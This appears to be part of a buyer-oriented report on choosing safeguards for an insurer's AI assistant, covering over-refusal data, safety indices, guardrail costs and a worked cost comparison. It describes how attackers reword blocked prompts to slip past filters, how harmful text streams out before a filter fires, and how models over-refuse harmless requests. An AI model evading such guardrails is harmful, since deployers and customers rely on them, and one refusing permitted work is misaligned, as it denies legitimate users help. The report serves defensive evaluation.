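Scale AI's work on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning shows that the effect of safety training on legitimate users can change from one stage to the next. The model began with a risk score of 25.8 and refused 8.0% of the harmless twins. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts cut the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut it to 15.3 but raised over-refusal to 12.5%, or about 22 extra refusals per 500 harmless requests.

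Scale AI had a better result with another Nemotron model, Bolt, on a problem that matters to insurers. It wrote 260 requests to profile people, such as ranking job candidates by their probable national origin, and paired each with a lawful version that left out the profiling. Extra training raised the share of profiling requests that Bolt declined from 8% to 59%. Bolt completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after the training.

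Bolt may have had an easier distinction to learn, since removing the profiling from a request changes the task itself, while a disguised request for weapons information can look much more like a legitimate one. The training also had small side effects, including slightly more refusals on a separate over-refusal test. Scale AI sells this kind of training, so it has an interest in showing that legitimate users lose little. Even so, a safer model isn't necessarily less helpful.

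### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index to put refusal and helpfulness into one number. Its four public evaluations are versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and the company's own adversarial test is the fifth. The index uses two rates:

- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.
- The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers.

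The score is an average that gives more weight to the refusal rate. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by the severity of the harms it tests. It chose only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

The limits are clearest in the risk taxonomy that it launched alongside the index with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners. Microsoft and NVIDIA had already published a taxonomy of the risks of open-weight models for businesses, which Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, introduced in October. The one behind the index has five areas:

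| Area | Examples in the first version | Examples left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal data |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, sycophancy |
| Bias | None | Profiling |

The insurer's main worries are in the right-hand column or missing altogether. Artificial Analysis left out privacy because the correct response depends so much on context. For example, a claims handler is allowed to open a customer's file but a stranger isn't. The insurer can use the index to check whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but not whether it will disclose one customer's claim to another.

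Artificial Analysis also tests open and closed models under different conditions. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer runs there. It runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. That is a fair test of what an attacker could get from a downloaded model. But an insurer that put a filter around an open model would probably block more harmful requests than the index measured, and more harmless ones too.

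### How the weights can decide the winner

If the index is an ordinary weighted average, its formula is

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate,

where w is the weight on refusals and is greater than one half. The choice of w can decide which model wins. Here are two invented models under two different weights, neither of which is meant to be the index's own:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 |
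|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.3 |

Model B scores higher when the weights are equal, but Model A does when refusals count for three-quarters of the score. They tie when the weight on refusals, w, is about 0.65. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a buyer who disagrees with them should look at the two rates separately.

Weighting refusals heavily also brings back part of the original problem. At w = 0.75, a model that refuses everything scores 75, while one that refuses 65% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one scores 73.8. A weighted harmonic mean would prevent this because it falls to zero when either rate is zero.

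The weights also don't reflect how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose the insurer gets 500 harmful requests a month and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Model A gives 10 harmful replies and refuses 2,000 harmless requests. Model B gives 50 harmful replies and refuses 500. Choosing A prevents 40 harmful replies but adds 1,500 refusals, or about 38 for each harmful reply prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harmful replies promise large payouts, but not if they are only rude poems.

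### Is over-refusal a small price to pay?

People who defend cautious models argue that refusing a harmless request does far less damage than answering a dangerous one. A student who can't get an answer about viruses is annoyed, but someone who gets real help with a biological weapon could kill thousands. Anthropic took roughly this view with Fable 5, when it chose to release the model quickly even if that meant overly broad safeguards.

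There is evidence that the danger is real. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions help in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, belongs to a class of models that beat specialised protein models at this task without being trained for it. The safeguards seem to work reasonably well. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

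Refusing a harmless question, such as one about mitochondria, protects nobody. It is worth doing only if the classifier can't block dangerous questions without blocking that one too. Nemotron's first stage of training suggests that developers can sometimes reduce risk without more refusals. The amount of over-refusal that is unavoidable probably differs by subject, and developers with less time will accept more of it.

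Critics of over-refusal say that it fails people with legitimate needs and drives them to less safe tools. The first claim has good support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a fifth of the harmless prompts that FORTRESS pairs with its harmful ones, and Fable 5's classifiers sent ordinary biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers, and planned a programme to give some biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards. Knight and colleagues add that over-refusal can obstruct people working to prevent the same harms the safeguards target.

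The evidence for the second claim is mostly indirect. Users who are refused can switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, but that doesn't show how many do. Some will instead rephrase the question, use a search engine, or give up. Finding out how many switch would take a study that followed people after a refusal.

The argument for caution is strong for questions about weapons but weak for most of what the insurer does. If its assistant refuses to discuss how burglars get in, the refusal prevents no catastrophe, and a customer may choose a worse lock. At the clinic, over-refusal can cause serious harm. A patient who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may already have taken an overdose, and a flat refusal could delay her treatment.

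### Measuring fidelity on the deployer's own traffic

Published tests can't tell the insurer how its own safeguards affect its own customers. It can find out by sending the same harmless requests to the assistant with the safeguards on and off:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations, remove personal details, and have a person confirm that the requests are harmless. Add extra requests on subjects near the line, such as theft, injuries and medication, and keep their results separate.
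2. For each request, list what a good reply must contain. The contracts that Liu and colleagues wrote for policy tests already have such a list.
3. Run every request under both conditions, with the same model version and reasoning level. Use test data and disconnected tools, so that nothing reaches a real customer.
4. Record any refusal, block or handover, along with the name of the model that answered.
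5. Have graders score the replies without knowing which condition produced them.

Running the requests with the safeguards off shows whether the safeguards caused a bad reply or the model couldn't give a good one anyway. For a similar reason, FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that AI companies should publish dangerous-capability results both before and after safeguards. In its tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but it also had the least chemistry knowledge of the models tested. A reader couldn't tell from a low compliance rate alone how much danger the safeguards were preventing.

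The insurer can switch off its own filters and system prompt, but not the developer's refusal training or, for a closed model, the filters on the developer's service. To estimate what legitimate users lose to the developer's safeguards, the insurer can send the same requests to a second model and look closely at any that the first refuses and the second answers well. It should also turn off its own safeguards one at a time, because a bad reply might come from a strict filter or from a single overcautious sentence in the system prompt.

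A model's replies vary even when the request and the safeguards stay the same, so some requests will get a better reply with the safeguards on by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 30 get a good reply only with the safeguards off and 8 get one only with them on. The net loss is 22 requests, or 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 3.4. If the insurer counted only the 30, it would overstate the loss by more than a third.

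A sample of past traffic leaves out people who stopped using the assistant because it didn't help them. A customer who got two useless replies may now phone instead, so her later questions won't appear in the logs. The insurer can look for such customers in its call records by checking how many callers tried the assistant first and what they had asked it.

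## What guardrails cost in money, delay and false alarms

If the insurer adds a guardrail to its assistant, it pays for every message the guardrail checks. Customers wait for each check to finish, and the guardrail wrongly blocks some of them. The expense, the delay and the number of false alarms depend mainly on the guardrail's design. Most published figures come from companies that measured their own guardrails.

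### Small text classifiers

A small text classifier sorts a message into "allow" or "block" without writing any text. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) compared two of them on Chinese questions about law and compliance. One scored messages by the words they contained, took about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the harmless questions. The other, a small language model with 322 million parameters, took about 22 milliseconds on a specialised chip and wrongly flagged 0.4%, or one question in 238.

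The small model performed this well only after training on the same kind of question. Before that, it flagged 36% of the harmless questions, apparently because they contained alarming words. One example was a question about whether posting radical slogans on foreign websites is a crime. An insurer's customers routinely write about arson, burglary and overdoses, so an off-the-shelf classifier could make the same mistake with their messages.

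### Separate guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge messages and replies. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, and gives a formula for the total wait:

total delay = input filter + main model + output filter + 2 × network delay.

Suppose the model takes 1,500 milliseconds to reply, the input filter takes 100, the output filter takes 150, and the network trip for each filter takes 20. The customer waits 1,790 milliseconds for the complete reply, about a fifth longer than without the filters. But many assistants show a reply as the model writes it, so without the filters she might have seen the first words after 300 milliseconds. If the output filter needs the complete reply, she waits the full 1,790 milliseconds to see anything.

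Average delays can also hide false alarms. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested filters for robots, harmless tasks took between 0.91 and 20.4 times as long with a guardrail as without one. The filter with the 0.91 ratio checked the robot's plans and wrongly flagged about 18% of harmless tasks at that stage, so it probably saved time by stopping tasks early.

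The money can be estimated from token prices, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Constitutional Classifiers* for Anthropic's filters. A pair of filters reads everything the main model reads and everything it writes, but writes almost nothing. If the input has N tokens and the reply has M, then

overhead = g × (N + M) ÷ (a × N + b × M),

where g is the filters' price per token, and a and b are the main model's prices for reading and writing a token.

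If a conversation has 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, filters priced at $0.20 per million tokens cost $900 over a million conversations. A main model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens costs $13,000 for the same conversations, so the filters add 7%. If the main model charges $0.10 and $0.40 instead, it costs $600, and the same filters add 150%. The insurer should therefore compare guardrails in dollars, because the percentage depends as much on the main model's price as on the filter's.

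Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) reports that running a second large guard model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone. The main model in that comparison probably had 9 billion parameters, about the same as the guard models tested, because the accuracy scores match those for a model of that size. The same guard would add a smaller percentage to the cost of serving a much larger model.

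### General models as judges

A deployer can also write its rules in ordinary language and ask a general model to apply them. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, did this with a policy of 106 lines meant to stop staff from pasting passwords, personal data or confidential plans into a coding assistant. It also covered prompt injection, but not jailbreaks in general. They work at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and their main judge was an OpenAI model running on Amazon's cloud. The table gives the results on 927 test prompts:

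| Judge | Forbidden prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% | 669 ms |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% | 350 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% | 864 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% | 372 ms |

The slowest 5% of the main judge's verdicts took about 2.4 seconds or longer. If the judge returns an error or no verdict within ten seconds, the system blocks the prompt. This is sensible when passwords are at stake, but on the insurer's website an outage at the judge's provider would block every customer's prompts.

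A more expensive judge isn't necessarily much more accurate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 3,000 custom policies, asking each which rules a conversation had broken. Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, whose own model was among the ten. On a score that counts exact and near matches, GPT-5.5 got 54.2%, Kimi K2.6 got 52.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 52.2%. Kimi and DeepSeek cost far less to run than the most expensive models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cheapest of the ten, scored 49.6%.

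None of these scores is good. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, as insurance rules usually do, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of broken rules in only 35% of cases. The task is easier for a guardrail that only has to detect whether any rule was broken, and newer models may do better.

A cheaper guard model can nearly match a more expensive one if it judges one rule at a time. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6% when it had to apply a whole policy, but 52.4% when the testers gave it each rule separately along with the related ones. GPT-5.5 gained only about one point from the same change. Judging each rule separately takes many more calls, since the policies averaged between 16 and 33 rules. The insurer could avoid most of these calls by checking only the few rules that would cost it money if broken.

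### How Uber made a judge fast

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks both the messages to Uber's assistants and their replies. The judge is an open-weight model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. On a single chip handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 60 milliseconds. These times exclude network and application delays, and each turn needs two checks.

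Three features of the design make this speed possible. The judge answers with a single token. About 93% of each prompt consists of instructions that never change, so the system processes them once and reuses the result. The system also rejects prompts above a length limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. An insurer that copied this design would have to decide how to handle prompts over the limit, such as a long letter from a customer's solicitor pasted into the chat.

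Uber ran the model on its own machines because closed models, reached over the internet, could not reliably meet its target of 100 milliseconds. It also rejected smaller models, mostly because they blocked too many harmless requests. One with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%. But in one test the chosen model let through 15% of the attacks, compared with 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of requests and wrongly allows under 2%.

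A guardrail's accuracy also depends on how the deployer writes its rules. On Uber's own benchmark, a judge with only a general description of the assistant caught 92.6% of attacks but just 57.3% of harmless requests outside the assistant's purpose. With a refined list of permitted uses, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of those out-of-scope requests, while wrongly blocking 3.6% of legitimate messages, about the same share as before. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden uses, the share of wrongly blocked messages rose to 8.2%.

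A list of permitted topics would keep the insurer's assistant from writing poems or doing homework. It wouldn't keep the assistant from promising to pay for a burst pipe, because the assistant is meant to discuss claims. To prevent such promises, the list applied to replies would have to distinguish explaining a claim from approving one.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

Probes are monitors that read a model's internal numbers as it writes. They add very little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a simple probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

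Alibaba's PGuard, a more elaborate probe, adds 3.6% to the serving cost for text and 1.9% for text with images, according to the company. On text it was about as accurate as a separate guard model, scoring 0.848 against 0.840 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

Only someone who runs the model can read its internal numbers. The insurer could install a probe on an open-weight model it hosts, but not on a closed model it reaches through a provider.

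Probes and some other classifiers can check a reply while the model is still writing it, so customers don't have to wait for the end. Of the unsafe replies PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their length. But the customer has already seen whatever came before the flag. When Sharma and colleagues cut replies off where their filter would have stopped them, 1.17% of jailbreak attempts had already produced harmful text.

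The insurer could lose more this way, because a promise to pay fits in one sentence. In one of Anthropic's public tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. The insurer should hold back any sentence about payment until the filter has checked all of it.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only the suspicious cases to a dearer one. Its average cost per conversation is

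cost = cheap check + e × dear check,

where e is the share of conversations the cheap check passes on. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, it costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier would cost on everything. Most of that, about 77%, goes on the first check. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of it.

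The cheap first check can be oversensitive, because its alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In Alibaba's test on simple, harmless instructions, PGuard alone flagged 0.215% of replies. Having a second model review the flagged replies cut this to 0.056%, or from about 61 replies to 16. But the second model can only clear alarms, so it can't catch an attack that the first check missed.

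The savings depend on the traffic. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, versions of PGuard flagged 7% to 10% of users' messages, so the second model would have far more to review. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real users send harmful requests.

A cascade doesn't always save time. Chen's cascade sent only 5.4% of messages to the small language model, but it averaged 42 milliseconds, about twice as long as using the small model for everything, because every message had to go through the slower word-based check first. The cascade did reduce the specialised chip's workload.

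### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of the same guardrail, which show how these costs have changed. Both generations use classifiers that target weapons-related content. The classifiers learn from artificial examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

An early prototype guardrail was very hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless subjects. In their automated tests, these cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. General models prompted to do the same job cost more and refused more harmless requests.

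The 2026 system starts with a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A separate classifier then reads the request and the reply together, and the system combines its score with the probe's. Reading both matters because attackers had learned to get replies in code, which looked innocent to a filter that saw only the reply. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the running costs of the two generations:

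| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

The 1% assumes that the system guards Claude Opus 4, a large model. The overhead would be a higher percentage on a cheaper one.

The new design accounts for less of the fall in refusals than the table suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused under 0.04%, less than the final system. The new design's clearest gain is its cost, which is 3.5% of the older design's.

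The new system may also be harder to break, but the evidence is thin. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older system's rate, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a guardrail with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer's assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. A guardrail catches 80% of the attacks and flags 0.6% of harmless conversations. It raises

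0.80 × 1,000 = 800 true alarms, and

0.006 × 999,000 = 5,994 false ones.

Only 800 of the 6,794 alarms, about 12%, are real. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are attacks, r the share of attacks the guardrail catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

A vendor's test can easily hide this. If half the test conversations are attacks, the same guardrail's alarms are real 99% of the time. The table shows what happens to the insurer's alarms when one number changes:

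| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 5,994 | 12% |
| The guardrail catches every attack | 1,000 | 5,994 | 14% |
| Attacks are ten times as common | 8,000 | 5,940 | 57% |
| It flags 0.05% of harmless conversations | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| It flags 3% of harmless conversations | 800 | 29,970 | 3% |

Cutting the false alarm rate raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching more attacks does, which is why a second check is so useful. If a more expensive model reviewed the 6,794 alarms, kept 95% of the real ones and cleared 90% of the false ones, 760 real and 599 false alarms would remain. More than half would then be real, but the system would miss 40 more attacks.

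The insurer also needs to know whether a vendor's false alarm rate is a share of checks, queries or conversations. A conversation with five messages and five replies goes through ten checks. If each check has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5.8% of harmless conversations of that length will trigger at least one. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of queries, so the share of conversations affected could be higher.

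The effect of a false alarm depends on what the guardrail does next. If it blocks the reply, nearly 6,000 customers a month get no answer. If it sends the conversation to an employee who needs two minutes to read it, the 6,794 alarms take about 226 hours a month. Because seven in eight alarms are false, staff may also stop reading the conversations carefully.

### Why two layers rarely multiply

The miss rates of two filters multiply only if the filters fail independently. Otherwise,

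share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when they are unrelated and rises as the filters miss more of the same attacks. Suppose one filter misses 20% of attacks and the other 10%, so that the square root comes to 0.12. With no correlation, 2% of attacks get past both filters. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 5.6%, and with 0.6 it is 9.2%, hardly better than the stronger filter alone.

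Failures of different safeguards can be highly correlated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards around one model and found that much of the correlation between their failures came from the requests themselves, since some are easier to get through whatever the defence. Even two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62 between the requests they succeeded on, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level.

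Most of the layers also did little to stop the attack. It succeeded on 74% of requests without a defence and on 3% with a guard classifier. One other safeguard lowered the rate to 65% and the remaining five made no measurable difference, so a deployer that judged its protection by the number of layers would have greatly overestimated it.

Attackers make the overlap worse by keeping the messages that get through. If they can see that a message was blocked, they can reword it until it passes the filter and still works on the model. Using the same model or the same training examples for two layers also makes it more likely that one trick fools both.

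Different kinds of filter may overlap less in which attacks they catch. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Luo (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks. No defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations added a lot of safety with little loss of usefulness. All the attacks were single messages, so the result may not hold for longer conversations.

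False alarms can add up when two filters are combined. If each flags a different 0.6% of harmless conversations, and either can block a conversation, the insurer gets almost 12,000 false alarms a month instead of 6,000. Before adding a second filter, the insurer should test how many attacks it catches that the first one misses.

### A cheap model with a guardrail, or a dearer model alone

Price is part of the case for a cheap model with a guardrail. At the invented prices used earlier, a million conversations cost $1,500 with the cheap model and its filters, and $13,000 with the more expensive model. There is also good evidence that a filter can make a weak model much harder to attack. The guard classifier that cut attack success from 74% to 3% was apparently protecting an open-weight model, judging by a description in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues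 treat the classifier, not the model behind it, as the main influence on how well a guarded system resists attack.

A guardrail is also easier to change. Uber updates its lists of permitted uses without retraining anything, and the insurer could do the same when it launches a new policy.

But the 3% came from one kind of attack. When the testers used another kind, with a thirtieth of the search effort, 19% of attacks got past the same guard. A cheap model that relies on one filter has little other protection once an attacker gets past it. A more expensive model that resists attacks itself doesn't depend on a single filter in this way, though saying it works "alone" is slightly misleading, because the strongest closed models in FAR.AI's tests came with their providers' own filters, whose cost is included in the price.

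*False Floors* (2026) also favours one strong model over a system that predicts each request's risk and chooses a model accordingly. Such systems did worse when conditions changed. In a fair retest, the best cascade did slightly less harm than the alternative but cost more than planned. The paper presents its advice as still untested, because nobody has yet measured safety, usefulness and inconvenience together.

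The cheap model and its filters save $11,500 a month, but 5,994 false alarms would wipe out that saving if each cost about $1.92. A phone call to an employee could cost more than that. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, each alarm would have to cost about $23 to wipe out the saving, so the cheap option looks much better. Neither figure includes the value of the more expensive model's better answers, which filters can't provide.

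The cheaper option is probably the better buy for a narrow, high-volume assistant whose guardrail rarely flags harmless customers. The more expensive model makes more sense when conversations are varied, false alarms are costly, or attackers have a strong reason to keep trying. The insurer has to enforce its own rules either way.

Some of those rules don't need a language model. If the claims database returns only the logged-in customer's records, she can't persuade the assistant to show her anyone else's. That check adds almost no expense or delay, and it raises no false alarms as long as the login records are right.

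## Choosing a configuration: thresholds, trade-offs and a worked example

Suppose the insurer has narrowed its search to three configurations. A is a strong model, B is a cheap one, and C is B with a guardrail that stops 80% of the attacks that would succeed against B but wrongly blocks another 0.6% of harmless conversations. The insurer expects 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 will be attacks. It estimates that a wrong refusal costs it $2, mainly because some customers phone instead, and that a successful attack costs $200. All these figures are invented, and the costs differ from those in the earlier guardrail example.

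| Configuration | Price per conversation | Attacks that succeed | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong model | $0.020 | 2% | 0.5% |
| B: cheap model | $0.004 | 20% | 0.3% |
| C: cheap model with guardrail | $0.005 | 4% | 0.9% |

None of the three is best at everything, so the insurer needs a rule for weighing price, attacks and refusals against each other. Four common rules do not all lead to the same choice.

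### A safety limit, then the lowest price

The insurer could set a limit on the attack success rate and buy the cheapest configuration that stays under it. With a limit of 5%, A and C qualify, and C is cheaper. With a limit of 3%, only A qualifies, and it costs four times as much as C.

This rule is easy to explain to a board, and it suits a buyer who has a real limit to meet. But it treats everything under the limit as equally safe, so it ignores that attacks succeed half as often against A as against C. It also ignores wrong refusals unless they have their own limit. A filter that met the limit but refused a tenth of all customers would be chosen over C if it cost slightly less.

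Sampling error matters most when the measured rate is near the limit. The insurer would need well over a thousand attacks to be confident that a configuration measured at 4% is really under 5%.

For an agent, the limit also has to cover unsafe actions, not just unsafe replies. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, attacked a small agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. Judged by the agent's final replies, a defence called Self-Eval, in which a model checks text for harm, cut the success rate of three kinds of attack to zero. Under one of those attacks, however, 94% of the agent's plans and 79% of its task-related tool interactions were still unsafe. An insurer that set its limit on replies alone could approve an assistant that opens a stranger's claim file but refuses to discuss it.

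The success rates in that experiment are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests about 52 tests per condition. With so few tests, even the result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%.

### Discarding what is worse on every count

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier. A buyer can discard the rest without deciding how much harm a refusal or an attack does, provided the comparison covers everything the buyer cares about.

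A, B and C are all on the frontier because each is better than each of the others on at least one measure. A fourth configuration that cost $0.006, let through 5% of attacks and refused 1% of harmless conversations would not be on the frontier, because C is better on all three measures.

Mia and colleagues' results show how the method works on real measurements. They put 16 defences around Llama 3.1 8B, tried nine kinds of attack, and separately measured refusals of safe requests from XSTest. The table gives some of the results:

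| Defence | Average attack success | Safe requests refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| ICD | 20.2% | 7.2% | 13.3 s |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
| PARDEN | 5.3% | 17.6% | 123.3 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 14.2 s |

SafeProbing dominates PARDEN and SmoothLLM, so a buyer could drop both. ICD also dominates having no defence, but its lead is only two requests out of 250 on refusals and a third of a second on time, so another run might remove either. A buyer should discard an option only when the gaps are larger than the margins of error.

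Prompt Guard refused every safe request in this set-up, but it stays on the frontier because no other defence in the table matches its attack success rate of zero, so none can dominate it. JBShield refused seven safe requests in eight, but it stays on the frontier because it is the fastest. The frontier therefore needs to be combined with a limit on each measure, to remove options that are excellent on one and useless on another. Adding more measures makes the problem worse, because each is another on which a poor option could be best.

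### Expected monthly loss

A buyer who can put a dollar value on each kind of failure can add everything up:

monthly loss = N × c + K × s × L + (N − K) × r × R.

- N is the number of conversations and K the number of attacks among them.
- c is the price per conversation.
- s is the share of attacks that succeed, and L the average loss from each success.
- r is the share of harmless conversations refused, and R the average loss from each refusal.

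For the insurer, that gives:

| Configuration | Running cost | Successful attacks | Wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | 20 × $200 = $4,000 | 4,995 × $2 = $9,990 | $33,990 |
| B | $4,000 | 200 × $200 = $40,000 | 2,997 × $2 = $5,994 | $49,994 |
| C | $5,000 | 40 × $200 = $8,000 | 8,991 × $2 = $17,982 | $30,982 |

C is the cheapest by $3,008 a month. Its guardrail adds $1,000 in running costs and about $12,000 in wrong refusals, but prevents $32,000 in losses from attacks.

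More than half of C's total comes from wrong refusals. Harmless conversations outnumber attacks so heavily that refusing another 0.1 percentage points of them costs about $2,000, as much as an extra percentage point of attack success. To improve C, the insurer should probably start by reducing the guardrail's wrong refusals. A guardrail that caught as many attacks but wrongly blocked only 0.05% of conversations would bring C's total down to about $20,000.

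The insurer's estimates of $200 and $2 are rough, so it should check how far they would have to move before the answer changed. If a successful attack costs L, A's total is $29,990 + 20L and C's is $22,982 + 40L. The two are equal when

L = ($29,990 − $22,982) ÷ 20 ≈ $350.

A is the best buy above about $350, and C is the best between about $81 and $350. Below about $81, B is the best buy because the guardrail costs more than the attacks it prevents.

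If a wrong refusal costs R instead of $2, A's total is $24,000 + 4,995R and C's is $13,000 + 8,991R, so A overtakes C when

R = ($24,000 − $13,000) ÷ 3,996 ≈ $2.75.

That is uncomfortably close to $2. Most refused customers may cost the insurer nothing, but if one in a hundred cancels a policy that would have earned it $300, that alone adds $3 to the average cost of a refusal and makes A the better choice.

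Errors in the test results could also change which configuration is best. C would lose its lead if its true attack success rate were 5.5% instead of 4%, or if it wrongly refused 1.05% of harmless conversations instead of 0.9%. A test on 1,000 harmless requests can't rule out the higher refusal rate, because nine refusals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference of roughly $24,000 a month.

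The insurer therefore has good evidence against B but doesn't know whether A or C is cheaper. If their costs are within a few thousand dollars of each other, it can reasonably choose A for its better answers, which the formula leaves out, or C because its guardrail is easier to adjust.

The formula also assumes that every configuration receives the same number of attacks, but fraudsters are likely to return to an assistant they have jailbroken and to tell others about it. If C's higher attack success rate led to 1,377 attacks a month while A still received 1,000, their totals would be equal.

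### A weighted score

Many published rankings convert each measurement to a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. One common method gives the best configuration on each count 1, the worst 0, and the others something in between. With equal weights on price, attacks and refusals, the insurer's three configurations score:

| Configuration | Price | Attacks | Refusals | Average |
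|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.61 |

B ranks first under this method, although it would cost the insurer $16,000 a month more than A. The method gives the gap between refusing 0.3% and 0.9% of conversations the same weight as the gap between 2% and 20% of attacks succeeding. At the insurer's prices, the first gap is worth about $12,000 and the second $36,000.

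Adding an option that nobody would buy can also change the winner. Suppose a vendor offers D, which has the same price and attack success rate as C but refuses 5% of harmless conversations. D stretches the scale for refusals, so C's 0.9% now scores nearly as well as B's 0.3%. C's average rises to 0.90 and it wins, even though A, B and C are unchanged.

F5, a security company that sells testing of AI systems, publishes an index that reports security alongside performance and cost. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* explains that a simple attack success rate counts trivial and serious breaches equally. The index's security score, CASI, has a maximum of 100 and accounts for how sophisticated an attack must be and how much computing it needs. A separate score for attacks by autonomous agents also considers how long the system resists and whether failed attacks reveal anything about its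 defences.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) include these results for August:

| Model | CASI | Performance | Risk-to-performance | Cost of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 59.9% | 0.83 | 61.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.56 | 45.6% | 0.73 | 15.46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 89.79 | 44.4% | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 23.7% | 0.68 | 6.16 |

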